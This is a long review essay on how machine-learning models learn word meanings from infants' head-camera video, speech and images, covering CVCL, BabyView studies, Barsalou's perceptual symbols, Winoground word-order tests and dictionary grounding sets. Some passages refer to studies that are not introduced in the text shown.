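Most of what people say around infants doesn't refer to anything in view. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a commercial AI model to compare each utterance in 2,441 hours of head-camera video with the frame from the same moment. The model classified 10% of the utterances as referring to something visible. Only 7% of all utterances named the thing, and most of the remaining references were phrases such as "look at that!" Two people checked a sample of 1,500 frames, and their ratings suggest that the true share of utterances referring to something visible is nearer 16%.

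Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, compared this kind of material with captioned photographs. They used CLIP to measure how similar each utterance or caption was to its image, before and after shuffling the pairs. Their score is 0 if the two distributions of similarities are the same, and 1 if they don't overlap. Captioned photographs scored 0.92, instructional videos 0.19 and infants' head-camera video 0.01. CLIP was trained on images and captions from the web, so it may miss some links between words and images in blurred or tilted video. A second model, trained on video as well as images, gave all three higher scores but ranked them in the same order.

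### Sixty-one hours of one child's experience

The best-known attempt to learn words from such recordings is *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It used 61 hours of head-camera video from one infant, known as S, recorded between 6 and 25 months of age. These recordings provided 600,000 video frames and 37,500 utterances. They came from SAYCam, a collection of video from three infants, recorded for about two hours a week from roughly 6 to 32 months of age. SAYCam totals 478 hours, according to *BabyVLM-V2* (2025).

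They called their model CVCL (Child's View for Contrastive Learning). Its image encoder first learned from S's video alone, without labels. Its language encoder gives each word an embedding and averages these over the utterance, ignoring word order. They then trained the model with a contrastive loss to match frames with utterances from the same moment. This is a form of cross-situational learning, and the model received no list of things that words might name.

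The test resembles one that psychologists use with infants. The model receives a word and four pictures and picks the picture whose embedding is most similar to the word's, so guessing would score 25%. The first version used frames from S's own recordings and 22 concepts, such as "ball", "crib" and "stairs". The second used 64 concepts and photographs of single objects on a white background, which looked very different from anything in the training video. The table compares CVCL with two weakened versions and two models that had more help:

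| Model | Frames from S's video | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Trained on shuffled pairs | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Untrained image encoder | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| Classifier trained on labelled frames | 81.6% | 90.7% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The shuffled version had the same frames and utterances as CVCL but scored close to chance, so CVCL must have learned from words and sights occurring together. The untrained image encoder did somewhat better than the shuffled version on S's video, but not on the new photographs.

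CVCL came within about five points of CLIP on S's video, although CLIP had learned from 400 million images with text. CLIP also did poorly on ambiguous categories such as "floor" and "hand", which suggests that the test limits the score and makes the small gap less impressive. On the new photographs, where CLIP made almost no mistakes, CVCL was only ten points above chance. It scored better than 50% on 16 of the 64 concepts and above chance on another 42. Some of the words were rare in its training data. "Pizza" and "kayak" occurred only three times each, compared with 481 times for "ball".

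The classifier used the same image encoder as CVCL but learned from frames that people had labelled with a single word. Trained on 1% of the labels, it scored 65.9% on S's video, slightly better than CVCL. Vong and colleagues estimate from this that one labelled example is as useful as at least seven examples of a word in ordinary speech.

CVCL makes errors on "hand" because S's family mostly said the word while S was playing with sand, and the model linked it to the sand. Nothing in the contrastive loss prevents the model from linking a word to the wrong referent when the two often occur together. If two words accompany the same sight, the loss is lowest when both have embeddings close to that sight.

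CVCL received language as transcripts rather than sound, so it didn't have to find words in continuous speech or recognise them in different voices. Vong and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that transcripts also leave out intonation and emphasis, which could help a learner. The experiment therefore only tests whether a learner that can already recognise words could work out what some of them refer to.

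The paper lists other differences between CVCL and a child. CVCL learned from still frames, which probably makes verbs harder to learn, and it went through the same recordings many times. It couldn't act or ask for anything, but it benefited from S's actions because the camera pointed wherever S turned to look.

### Other children and larger recordings

One child's recordings might have been unusually easy to learn from, and the frames in the first test came from the same videos as the training data. Vong and Lake (2025) addressed both problems in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* by transcribing the recordings of all three SAYCam children with speech-recognition software. A model trained on automatic transcripts of the original videos scored 56.9% on the 22 concepts. One trained on a separate set of videos of S scored 57.1%, so it had not simply memorised the scenes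 in the test. Combining the two sets provided about 3.5 times as much data as the original study but raised the score only to 63.2%.

On a new test of 41 concepts, again with four choices, the best models for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. In some of the videos of the child whose model scored lowest, the parents often talked to each other about things unrelated to what the child was looking at, and Vong and Lake suspected that this lowered the score.

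The largest study so far, by Frank and colleagues, used 2,441 hours of mainly English-language recordings from 48 children in BabyView, a newer collection of head-camera video. To separate learning to see from learning words, they kept each image encoder fixed and trained only the word embeddings and the layer that connects them to the images. Some encoders had been trained only on BabyView video, while others were versions of DINO trained on about 1.7 billion internet images without captions or labels.

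In a test on 60 common objects, the model with the largest internet-trained encoder chose the right photograph 81.6% of the time. The photographs came from the set used in the harder of Vong and colleagues' two tests. Models with encoders trained on BabyView did far worse at every amount of data, though clearly above chance with the larger amounts. Both kinds of encoder could sort the test photographs into the right categories almost perfectly. The internet-trained encoders must therefore have helped mainly during training, when the model had to pick out objects in cluttered video.

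The other important factor was whether the speech referred to anything visible. When Frank and colleagues trained their best model only on the 10% of utterances that seemed to do so, its score rose to 88.8%. Removing those utterances lowered accuracy sharply, while removing the same number of other utterances raised it slightly. Infants have no AI model to filter speech for them, but they could do some of the filtering by following a speaker's gaze or pointing. The number of children the data came from made little difference when the total amount of data was the same.

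Lin and colleagues had much worse results with an earlier, 863-hour release of BabyView. They allowed no outside data, so the image and language encoders both had to learn from BabyView. They tested nouns and adjectives from the training vocabulary, including rare ones, and guessing would score 50%. A contrastive model scored 53.4%, and a model that learned by generating captions scored 51.2%. The same contrastive design scored 68.8% after training on a similar number of captioned photographs.

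Lin and colleagues tested whether mismatched speech caused the difference by giving a growing share of the photographs the wrong captions. With three quarters of the captions shuffled, the contrastive model still scored 64.3%, and it fell to chance only when they shuffled all of them. They conclude that alignment between words and images drives learning. But the model did much better with one correct caption in four than with infant video, where perhaps one utterance in six or ten fits the scene. That difference in alignment seems too small to explain the large gap in scores. The rest of the gap may come from the images, because photographers usually put an object in the middle of the frame and in focus. This would fit Frank and colleagues' finding that learning to see from infant video is the harder part.

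*Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes a model that learns from scratch to see and to link words to images at the same time. It also addresses whether a model can learn words from a single pass through recordings of a child's experience, which would be closer to a child's situation than 20 or 100 passes.

### Putting the sound back

All of these follow-ups train on text. Khorrami and Räsänen instead trained their model on real speech, but replaced the infant's surroundings with photographs and spoken captions from SpokenCOCO. They chose the captions so that 80 kinds of object were named as often as Clerkin and Smith's counts implied. The photographs didn't show the same objects as the infants' tables, so they matched objects to mealtime words by rank, giving the most common object in the photographs the rate of the most common word, and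 so on.

The simulated infant received only sound for its first six months, while its speech encoder learned to predict hidden stretches of sound in 1,049 hours of audiobooks and spoken captions. Its image encoder was a version of DINO already trained on ImageNet. The model then trained on two, four or six simulated months of photographs with captions. Six months of this second stage included 4,351 namings of objects, ranging from 6 for the rarest object to 267 for the most common.

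Khorrami and Räsänen then played the model single words and checked whether it matched each one more closely to the right object than to a wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The model scored 57.8% at a simulated age of 8 months, 67.8% at 10 months and 72.8% at 12 months, when only 5 of the 80 words were still at chance. It also got better at recognising the same word in different voices, scoring 60.1% after listening alone and 80.7% at 12 months, though the captions added little to the total amount of speech it had heard.

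When Khorrami and Räsänen left out the six months of listening, their model learned nothing measurable. Earlier speech–image models worked without such a stage, but the 2016 model by Harwath's group learned from 111,400 captioned photographs. A few thousand namings are apparently too few to teach a network both how to recognize spoken words and what they refer to, but they are enough for it to start linking words to things if it can already tell speech sounds apart.

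Naming some objects far more often than others gave the model no advantage. When every object was named equally often, the score at 10 months was 70.1%, slightly higher than with the natural rates. Objects named more often in the captions did tend to have higher scores, but an object's size in the picture made no difference.

Khorrami and Räsänen matched the number of namings to real life, but not the speech around them. Every utterance in the second stage was still a caption describing the photograph, whereas five in six real-life utterances refer to nothing in view. They argue that the simulation is probably no easier than real life, since it also lacks infant-directed speech and social cues. This is hard to accept because Lin and colleagues' models learned far more from captioned photographs than from infant video.

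In 2022, Mitja Nikolaus and colleagues trained a speech model on episodes of *Peppa Pig*. Räsänen reports that it learned the meanings of some words and utterances, even though the characters often talk about things that are not on the screen. This is better evidence than success with captions that a model can learn from what an infant sees and hears, since nobody wrote the dialogue to describe the pictures. But the makers of a cartoon for young children have good reason to keep the drawings simple and the speech clear, while the sights and speech in a home are not simplified in this way.

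The sound in real homes is a serious obstacle. Speech around infants is typically only 0 to 10 decibels louder than the background noise. Marvin Lavechin and colleagues trained STELA, the model that learns by predicting sound, on recordings from wearable devices in English- and French-speaking homes. STELA lost the advantage in its training language that it had shown when trained on audiobooks. Some of this advantage returned when the researchers helped the model separate speech from other noise and one speaker from another, and added artificial variation to the recordings. A model that learns words from such recordings would have to separate these sounds as well as work out what the words refer to.

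In 2019, Räsänen and Khorrami trained a model on sound from infants' head-mounted cameras, using about 3.5 hours of speech about things the infants were attending to. The model began to show some knowledge of words and speech sounds. But it received human-written labels for what each infant was attending to instead of the images, whereas CVCL used real images but not real sound.

In a March 2026 review, Räsänen wrote that no study had combined real sound and images from infants at a realistic scale. This still seems to be true, since the BabyView studies that followed in May and October both used automatic transcripts. There is good evidence for each half of the task, but nobody appears to have shown that a machine can learn words from what an infant actually sees and hears.

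### How much a child needs

Children between 18 and 24 months understand about 300 words on average. The table assumes 4,000 waking hours a year, as Frank and colleagues do, and 2 to 7 million words a year, the range Vong and colleagues cite.

| Learner | Hours | Language | Other training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVCL | 61 | 225,000 words | None | 61.6% on 22 words, four choices |
| Khorrami and Räsänen's model | 1,049 of listening, plus captions | 4,351 namings | ImageNet photographs | 72.8% on 80 words, two choices |
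| Frank and colleagues' best model | 2,441 | About 1.7 million utterances | 1.7 billion images | 81.6% on 60 words, four choices |
| Child aged 18 to 24 months | 6,000 to 8,000 | 3 to 14 million words | None | Understands about 300 words |

CVCL's 61 hours of video amount to less than a week of a child's waking life, and a child would hear its 225,000 words in about two to six weeks. Vong and colleagues estimate that these were 0.8% to 2.2% of the words S heard over the whole period, but the figures in their paper work out to 2% to 7%. Either way, a model can begin to link common nouns to things with far less language than a child hears. The model's results are not directly comparable with a child's, though, because picking one picture out of four is easier than understanding a word in conversation, and a child's 300 words include some that don't name objects.

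The best vision model needed far more data than a child does. It was trained on 1.7 billion images, which would take about 118 years of waking life to see at one image a second. Evolution may have given infants a head start that these networks lack, or infants may learn more from each hour of looking. Frank and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

Children and models also improve at different times. By their first birthday, children have had more hours of experience than any of Frank and colleagues' models, yet they recognise few of the words in the test. They then learn quickly during their second year. The models start learning from small amounts of data but improve much more gradually. Frank and colleagues suggest that children speed up because their memory, attention, vision and understanding of other people are developing at the same time. Their models had fixed image encoders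 and no social abilities, so nothing comparable could develop during training.

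## From object names to actions, sentences and abstract ideas

The models described so far mostly learn names for visible things, but most language has other uses. People also say what things do, how they are related and what is not the case, and they talk about abstract ideas, such as truth, that cannot be seen. In *Perceptual symbol systems*, Barsalou (1999) tried to show that stored perception can represent all of this without amodal symbols.

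### Building a scene from parts

Barsalou calls a stored fragment of perception that can later stand for things in the world a perceptual symbol. A person's perceptual symbols for one kind of thing, such as clouds, form an organised store that can produce many different simulations of it. He calls this store a simulator, and argues that relations have simulators too. Someone who sees a balloon above a cloud can attend to the two regions of space and ignore what fills them. After many such experiences, the person can simulate *above* as two empty regions, one over the other, with attention on the upper one. To simulate *below*, the person attends to the lower region instead.

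To understand "a balloon above a cloud", a person simulates two regions, one above the other, and fills the upper one with a balloon and the lower one with a cloud. Swapping the balloon and the cloud gives a different scene. Barsalou calls this ability to form new combinations productivity. A region can also contain another relation. If the lower region contains a jet to the left of a cloud, the person simulates a balloon above a jet that is to the left of a cloud, and in principle this nesting can continue indefinitely.

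These combinations depend on the objects' properties. Barsalou notes that it is easy to imagine a chair running but hard to imagine a watermelon running, because a watermelon has no legs. People would imagine a sofa running differently from a chair, although probably nobody has seen either run. An amodal formula such as RUN(CHAIR) would need extra facts about legs to give the same result.

The psychologists and philosophers who commented on the paper asked how the theory would work in practice. Shimon Edelman and Elise Breen thought Barsalou had not explained what holds the parts of a simulation together, and suggested that the parts' positions in an image could do it. Barsalou agreed, and proposed using their positions in time as well. Daniel Dennett and Christopher Viger complained that he had written specifications for a system without providing a model of one. Barsalou conceded that he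 had no full computational account, and said that building one would require a way to represent space and time.

### Making a claim about the world

In Barsalou's account, a person makes a claim when they bind a simulation to something they perceive, but not when they merely imagine something. When a person sees a shape in the sky, their simulator for jets produces a simulation that fits it, and the two fuse. This fusion amounts to the proposition that the shape is a jet. The person can then infer what is out of sight, such as the passengers and the fuel, and predict that the jet will eventually land.

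A proposition is false if its simulation doesn't fit the scene. Negation also requires simulating an absence. To think that there is no balloon above the cloud, a person simulates the cloud and the space above it, and notes that the space contains no balloon. If the sky matches this simulation, the negative claim is true.

Barsalou's account goes further than Harnad's, which offered no sensory grounding for "not". But it still needs something to mark which absence the person means, because an empty region lacks a kite as much as it lacks a balloon. In his diagram, a crossed-out line between the balloon simulator and the region does this, but it looks very much like the amodal symbol he wanted to avoid. His best candidate for a perceptual replacement is the experience of expecting something and not getting it, which he thinks infants have from birth when food or comfort fails to arrive.

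### Truth and "or"

Metaphor is a popular way to connect abstract ideas with perception. People might understand anger, for example, as hot liquid bursting from a container. Barsalou accepts that metaphors enrich such concepts, but argues that someone who knew only this metaphor would hardly know what anger is. People know anger directly from having a goal blocked, from the strong feeling that follows and from what they do next.

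Barsalou recommends the same kind of analysis for every abstract concept. The analyst finds the sequence of events in which the concept comes up, works out what a person perceives and feels during it, and picks out the part the concept concerns. Barsalou considers the internal states essential because he holds that perception of the outside world alone cannot represent abstract concepts.

Barsalou proposes that one everyday sense of "true" is a simulator for the experience of successfully fitting a simulation to what you perceive. If someone tells you that there is a balloon above a cloud outside, you simulate the scene, look out of the window and try to fit the simulation to what you see. If it fits, you might say "It's true". The simulator develops after many such occasions.

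For "or", he imagines a person trying to remember what was between a tree and a barn. The person pictures a horse there, then a cow, then a horse again, and says "There was a horse or a cow between the tree and the barn". Because the two animals never appear together, this "or" means one or the other but not both. Adding a third picture, of both animals together, gives the "or" that allows both.

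Fred Adams and Kenneth Campbell objected that the first analysis explains matching, not truth, since a person who pictures a fork and then sees one also experiences a match. They added that the speaker in the example already says "true", so the example may rely on the meaning of the English word, which the theory was supposed to explain. Barsalou answered that matching compares two things of the same sort, such as two birds, whereas truth compares a simulation with the situation it is supposed to be about. This separates the two concepts but assumes that the simulation is about something, and how a mental state comes to be about anything is a large part of what a theory of meaning has to explain.

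Mark Siebel raised the case of someone who mistakes a horse for a donkey. The simulation of a donkey seems to fit, so he asked whether it is true that the animal is a donkey. Barsalou replied that the person would believe so until further evidence turned up. But believing it wouldn't make it true, so Barsalou's analysis seems to cover how people take something to be true better than what makes it true.

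Other objections were lists of hard cases. Adams and Campbell asked about the chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides, which is easy to define but impossible to picture accurately. William Brewer listed entropy, democracy, "therefore" and "because". Barsalou worked through a few such cases. He suggested that a person can think about the end of time by simulating the end of a familiar process, such as walking, and applying it to everything, so that all the clocks stop. He said he lacked the space for the rest and that his critics had apparently not tried his method. He also pointed out that amodal theories must explain these concepts too, since writing TRUE(X) doesn't explain what truth is. This is fair, but it doesn't show that perception can supply the missing content.

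There was little evidence either way. In a pilot study by Barsalou and Karen Olseth Solomon, people mentioned more features of events and internal states when describing concepts such as truth and magic than when describing cars and watermelons. An amodal theory could also explain that result.

### Why verbs are harder than nouns

In *Modelling Human Word Learning and Recognition Using Visually Grounded Speech*, Merkx, Scholten and colleagues (2022) measured their speech–image model's weakness with verbs. They played it single words and counted how many of the photographs it retrieved showed the right thing or action. Previous work had tested only nouns.

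Still photographs are part of the reason, since a child with both feet off the ground could be running, jumping or falling. Actions also look different depending on who performs them. Barsalou mentions that people, horses, crabs and spiders all run differently, so pictures of running probably have less in common than pictures of dogs. The model's image encoder also came from a network trained to classify objects in labelled photographs, and features that distinguish a dog from a horse may not help much in distinguishing sitting from standing up.

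Video should help with the first of these problems, and Räsänen expects actions to be much easier to extract from moving images. The model that Nikolaus and colleagues trained on *Peppa Pig* learned some meanings from video, but this doesn't by itself show that it learned verbs from movement.

Some verbs would stay ambiguous no matter how good the video was. Barsalou uses the sentences "Marshall gave Rick a watch" and "Rick received a watch from Marshall" to show that people remember the gist of a sentence and forget its wording. A camera would record the same event for both. To learn how "gave" differs from "received", a learner has to notice which person comes first in the sentence, which already requires some grammar. Verbs such as "want" and "know" are even harder, because a camera cannot record wanting or knowing. It also cannot record what lifting something feels like, which Barsalou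 counts as part of the concept of lifting.

### How a similarity score can lose word order

The same words in a different order can describe opposite events. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (Bhattacharya, 2026) gives the example of "The dog is chasing the cat" and "The cat is chasing the dog". Barsalou's simulations would represent these events differently, because the chaser and the chased occupy different regions. An embedding is a single list of numbers with no such regions, so the network has to encode the difference in some other way.

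Some networks cannot do this at all. CVCL, the model trained on one child's head-camera video, averages the embeddings of the words in an utterance. Addition gives the same result in any order:

(dog + chasing + cat) / 3 = (cat + chasing + dog) / 3

Both captions therefore have the same similarity to every photograph. Models that compare each moment of speech with each region of the image can have the same weakness. If "dog" best matches the region showing the dog and "cat" the region showing the cat, the average of the best matches is equally high for both captions, unless a word's embedding changes with its place in the sentence.

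CLIP's text encoder does take account of word order, so it could represent the two captions differently. But contrastive training seldom gives it a reason to. Suppose an encoder ignores word order and gives the caption "The dog is chasing the cat" a similarity of 0.8 to any photograph of a chase between a dog and a cat, and 0.1 to anything else. With a temperature of 0.1, the loss depends on which photographs happen to be in the batch:

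| Photographs in the batch | Share of the right one | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The right one and two unrelated ones | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| The same three and one of a cat chasing a dog | 0.500 | 0.694 |

An encoder trained to match photographs with captions can get a low loss from the nouns alone, without learning which animal is chasing which. Training pushes it to distinguish "a dog chases a cat" from "a cat chases a dog" only when a batch contains photographs of both events, which is rare.

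### Winoground and ARO

In 2022 Tristan Thrush and colleagues introduced Winoground, a test made of 400 sets of two photographs and two captions. The captions contain the same words in a different order, and each is right for only one of the photographs. A model has to give a similarity to all four combinations, as in this invented example:

| | "The dog is chasing the cat" | "The cat is chasing the dog" |
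|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog chasing a cat | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Photograph of a cat chasing a dog | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The text score counts the sets in which each photograph is more similar to its own caption than to the other caption, as in this example. The image score counts the sets in which each caption is more similar to its own photograph than to the other photograph. The model fails this test here because both captions are more similar to the first photograph. The group score counts only the sets that meet both conditions.

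Guessing gives a text score and an image score of 25% each. A model that guesses passes the group test only when the two correct pairs have the two highest of the four similarities, which happens one time in six, or 16.7%. Bhattacharya puts this chance at 6.3%, which would be right only if the text and image scores were independent. People scored 85.5% on the group test, while the models Thrush and colleagues tested scored close to chance.

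ARO (attribution, relation and order) followed in 2023 with more than 50,000 cases. Bhattacharya recounts that BLIP, a model that can process an image and a caption together, preferred "the grass is eating the horse" to the correct caption with 81% confidence. Researchers later found that many of ARO's wrong captions, like this one, are implausible whatever the picture shows, so a model could reject them from knowledge of language alone. Winoground avoids this problem because each of its captions correctly describes one of the photographs.

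In response to both tests, researchers trained CLIP on deliberately altered captions, which supply the mismatches that ordinary batches lack. One such model, NegCLIP, improved substantially on ARO. But a more recent method of this kind, in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026), produced relatively small gains on Winoground. Some of Winoground's difficulty comes from unclear pictures and ambiguous captions rather than from word order.

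### Newer results on word order

The Winoground scores in the table come from Bhattacharya and from *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025). SigLIP is a contrastive model like CLIP. The last three models are multimodal language models, which take in images as well as text.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
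| CLIP | 30.8% | 11.3% | 9.0% |
| SigLIP | | | 10.3% |
| BLIP | 48.5% | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 45.3% | 36.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 74.5% | 72.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | | | 69.8% |

CLIP's image score is less than half of what guessing would give, as one would expect from a model that hardly distinguishes the two captions. If the captions' embeddings are nearly the same, both will usually be closer to the same photograph and the model will fail, as in the invented example.

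Contrastive models do retain some information about word order, though. Zhu and colleagues proposed an easier score, which requires only that the two correct pairs have a higher total similarity than the two wrong ones. The invented example passes, with 0.59 against 0.57. SigLIP's score rises from 10.3% to 67% on this measure, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4.1 reaches 91.4%, which the paper presents as the first result above human performance. But the comparison is unfair to people, because their 85.5% comes from the stricter score, on which GPT-4.1 was about 16 points behind them.

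Multimodal language models have two advantages here. First, they can relate each word to the image while processing the sentence, instead of reducing the sentence and the image to one embedding each and comparing the two. This doesn't require a very large model. *BEiTScore* (2026) describes a smaller network that also processes the image and caption together, and it consistently beats chance on Winoground. Second, multimodal language models have usually learned from an enormous amount of text, in which word order constantly matters. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking have since been overtaken by more capable models, so their scores probably understate what is now possible.

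Even so, Qwen3-VL did slightly better when the structure of each caption was made explicit. Bhattacharya used a grammar program to break each caption into triples such as dog–chasing–cat, and had the model select the ones relevant to the picture before judging the match. This raised its group score from 62.8% to 66.0%. Adding information from the triples to CLIP's similarity scores made no difference, and adding triples to LLaVA's instructions lowered its score from 27.5% to 20.3%. The triples are close to the amodal formulas that Barsalou hoped to replace, and they helped only the model that could already follow most of the captions.

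### Grammar from speech

Researchers often test grammar with minimal pairs, which are two phrases that differ in one respect and only one of which is grammatical. BabySLM, introduced by Lavechin and colleagues in 2023, uses minimal pairs drawn from the kind of language children typically hear. One pair, as Räsänen describes it, is "The good mom" and "The mom good". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical phrase, so guessing would score 50%.

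According to *From Babble to Words* (2024), the highest grammar score in the original study was 70.4%, from BabyBERTa, a small language model trained on 5 million words of transcribed speech to children. No model trained on sound did better. *From Babble to Words* trained larger models on 100 million words, including some that received streams of phonemes instead of ordinary text. All of them beat BabyBERTa, and the best scored 94.9%. A model can therefore learn simple grammar without spelling, at least if it receives each phoneme as the same symbol every time.

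A large part of the difficulty seems to be that raw sound isn't already divided into symbols. Räsänen compares two networks that learn by predicting what comes next. Jeffrey Elman's 1990 network predicted letters and words, and developed categories of words. A more recent network predicts the sound of speech, and learns about speech sounds and speakers. A network that predicts sound can improve for a long time by learning about voices and vowels before grammar makes much difference to its predictions.

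Models trained on sound pick up some patterns longer than a word. *ZeroSyl* (2026) describes a model that divides speech into syllable-like units and was trained on 6,000 hours of recordings. It chose the continuation that fitted a spoken story 68.0% of the time. Choosing correctly takes some sense of the topic, but not necessarily any grammar.

Photographs can help a model learn grammar when the grammar changes what the picture shows. Merkx and colleagues tested whether their model distinguished singular from plural by checking whether the photographs it retrieved showed one thing or several, and it did so only to a limited extent. The Japanese model's attention to the particle *ga* is weaker evidence, since a model can attend to a particle without having learned its function. Many other grammatical distinctions don't show in a photograph. For example, "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog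 is chasing the cat" could describe the same photograph.

### What association alone has taught

Machines have learned names for common visible objects from images and sound alone. The clearest case is DenseAV, whose encoders started without any training on labels or text. The evidence for plurals is weaker, because the image encoder in the plurals experiment had learned from labelled photographs. The models described here have not learned most verbs from images and sound alone, or who does what to whom. The models that do well on word order had learned from large amounts of text, so they don't show that association with images is enough.

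Abstract words are harder still to learn, and Barsalou's analysis of truth helps to explain why. In his account, a person learns "true" by associating the word with the *experience* of a successful fit between a description and a scene. A speech–image model makes a similar comparison when it computes how well a caption fits an image, yet it has no concept of truth, much as Adams and Campbell would have predicted. Its similarity score is an output used in training and is never part of its perceptual input, so the model can pair "true" only with whatever is in the photograph.

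A designer could feed the score back into the network as a further input and say "true" whenever the score was high. That might teach the network to use the word correctly about pictures. It would not help with "because" or "democracy", since nobody has specified a corresponding internal signal for either word.

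## What text alone teaches about the perceptible world

People learn a lot about things they have never perceived. Few have seen a volcano erupt, but most know roughly what happens because they have heard or read about it. Harnad's scheme allows for this because only some words have to connect directly to perception. The rest can be defined using those words, as "zebra" can be defined using "horse" and "stripes". If very few words need that direct connection, text might teach nearly everything else.

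### How few words a dictionary needs

Harnad left the number open in 1990. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, a team that included him, estimated it by treating dictionaries as graphs. Each word is a point, and an arrow runs from every word in a definition to the word it defines. The analysis leaves out grammatical words such as "a" and "not". A toy dictionary, which extends the earlier one about brooks, shows how it works:

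| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| small | not large |
| large | not small |
| brook | a small stream |
| stream | a small river |
| river | a very large brook |
| rivulet | a small brook |
| trickle | a small rivulet |

No definition uses "trickle", so a learner can leave it until last. Once "trickle" is removed, no remaining definition uses "rivulet", so it can be removed too. The five words left are the dictionary's Kernel. Their definitions form two loops, one between "small" and "large" and the other among "brook", "stream" and "river".

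A learner who knows no word in a circle can't learn any of its words from definitions alone, so at least one word from each circle has to be learned some other way, and one from each is enough. Someone who knows "small" and "river" can work out "large" and "stream", then "brook", "rivulet" and "trickle". A smallest possible set of starting words is called a minimal grounding set. This dictionary has six of them, each with two words.

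Real dictionaries have the same structure on a larger scale:

| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Minimal grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The word counts include only each word's first meaning for a given part of speech. Finding the smallest set is very hard in a large graph, so the last two figures are only close to the minimum. Even so, 1% to 2% of the words are enough to define all the others. For the smaller dictionaries, that is only slightly more than the roughly 300 words a child understands before age two.

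They are not the same words, though. Between 51% and 84% of each minimal grounding set comes from the Core, a part of the Kernel whose definitions use no words from outside it. In the toy dictionary, the Core is "small" and "large". In real dictionaries, Core words are common and people learn them young, but they are less concrete than the rest of the Kernel. A grounding set therefore can't consist only of names for visible objects, which are most of what speech–image models have learned.

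The figures are also a minimum because they leave out other things a learner may need. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues treat a definition as an unordered set of words, so they assume the learner already knows grammar. They also set aside words for sensations, such as "ochre" or "acetic", which they think a person has to see or smell firsthand. And a dictionary definition is often too brief for anyone to recognise the thing it defines.

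### Learning a category by being told

Harnad and Angelo Cangelosi call learning a category from a description "symbolic theft", because the learner avoids the work of trial and error, which they call "sensorimotor toil". *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft* (Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad, 2000) tested whether a network could recognise by sight a category it had learned only through words. Ten small networks first learned to name images of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles. They then received only words, which paired "circle" and "square" with "symmetric", and "ellipse" and "rectangle" with "asymmetric".

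When shown the images again, the networks gave the right new name 92% of the time, compared with 63% for networks that had skipped the four shape names. This is good evidence that grounding can pass from old words to new ones, as Harnad proposed for "zebra". However, the task was fairly easy because the networks already represented circles and squares as more similar to each other than to the other two shapes.

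Cangelosi and Harnad, in *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil*, compared two ways of learning in a simulated world of mushrooms. Each forager was a small neural network that had to eat mushrooms with black spots, mark the location of those with a dark stalk, and return to any that had both. All the foragers learned to eat and mark by trial and error. Some then learned which mushrooms to return to by examining their features, and others by listening to the calls that foragers made when eating and marking.

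The best foragers that learned from calls returned to an average of 54.7 mushrooms, compared with 44.1 for the best that learned from features. When the two kinds competed to reproduce, the call learners took over the whole population in under ten generations. But the simulation made learning from calls easy, because the calls were the same for every mushroom worth returning to, while each mushroom had five features, three of them irrelevant.

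In both experiments, the learners already had names grounded in perception before anyone told them anything. The results show how much language can add to perception, but a text-only model has no grounded names to start from.

### How word use reflects perception

A text-only model can still learn something about how things look and sound, because what people perceive affects which words they use together. Suppose a collection of text uses four colour words to describe four things this often (the counts are invented):

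| | sunset | flame | lemon | leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| orange | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| yellow | 2 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| green | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 |

The cosine between "red" and "orange" is 0.99, compared with 0.45 for "red" and "yellow" and 0.10 for "red" and "green". These values, calculated from word counts alone, put the colours in the order of the rainbow.

Large models recover this kind of structure for several senses. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge how similar pairs of stimuli were. The tests covered pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and timbre, and the models' answers correlated with people's in all six. The models' answers also reproduced the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, in which notes an octave apart lie close together.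 These models are now old. GPT-4 had also trained on images, so GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 provide the clearest evidence about text alone. The models may have succeeded partly because they had read about colour wheels and octaves.

Knowing only how similar colours are to one another can leave open which colour is which. Turning a colour wheel changes which colour is at the top but leaves the distances between colours the same. A learner who knew only that colours form an evenly spaced circle could not tell which point was red.

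### Where text-trained models agree with people

Judging colours or pitches requires knowledge of one sense at a time, but Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge of several senses and of movement. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, they compared models' ratings of about 4,442 ordinary words, from "flower" to "justice", with those of thousands of people. Seven of the 18 scales measured qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a given sense, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a given part of the body.

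GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. For each model and scale, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with each other. The table counts the cases in which they found no evidence that it did:

| Scales | Text-only models | Models with images |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 6 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
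| Senses | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Movement | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

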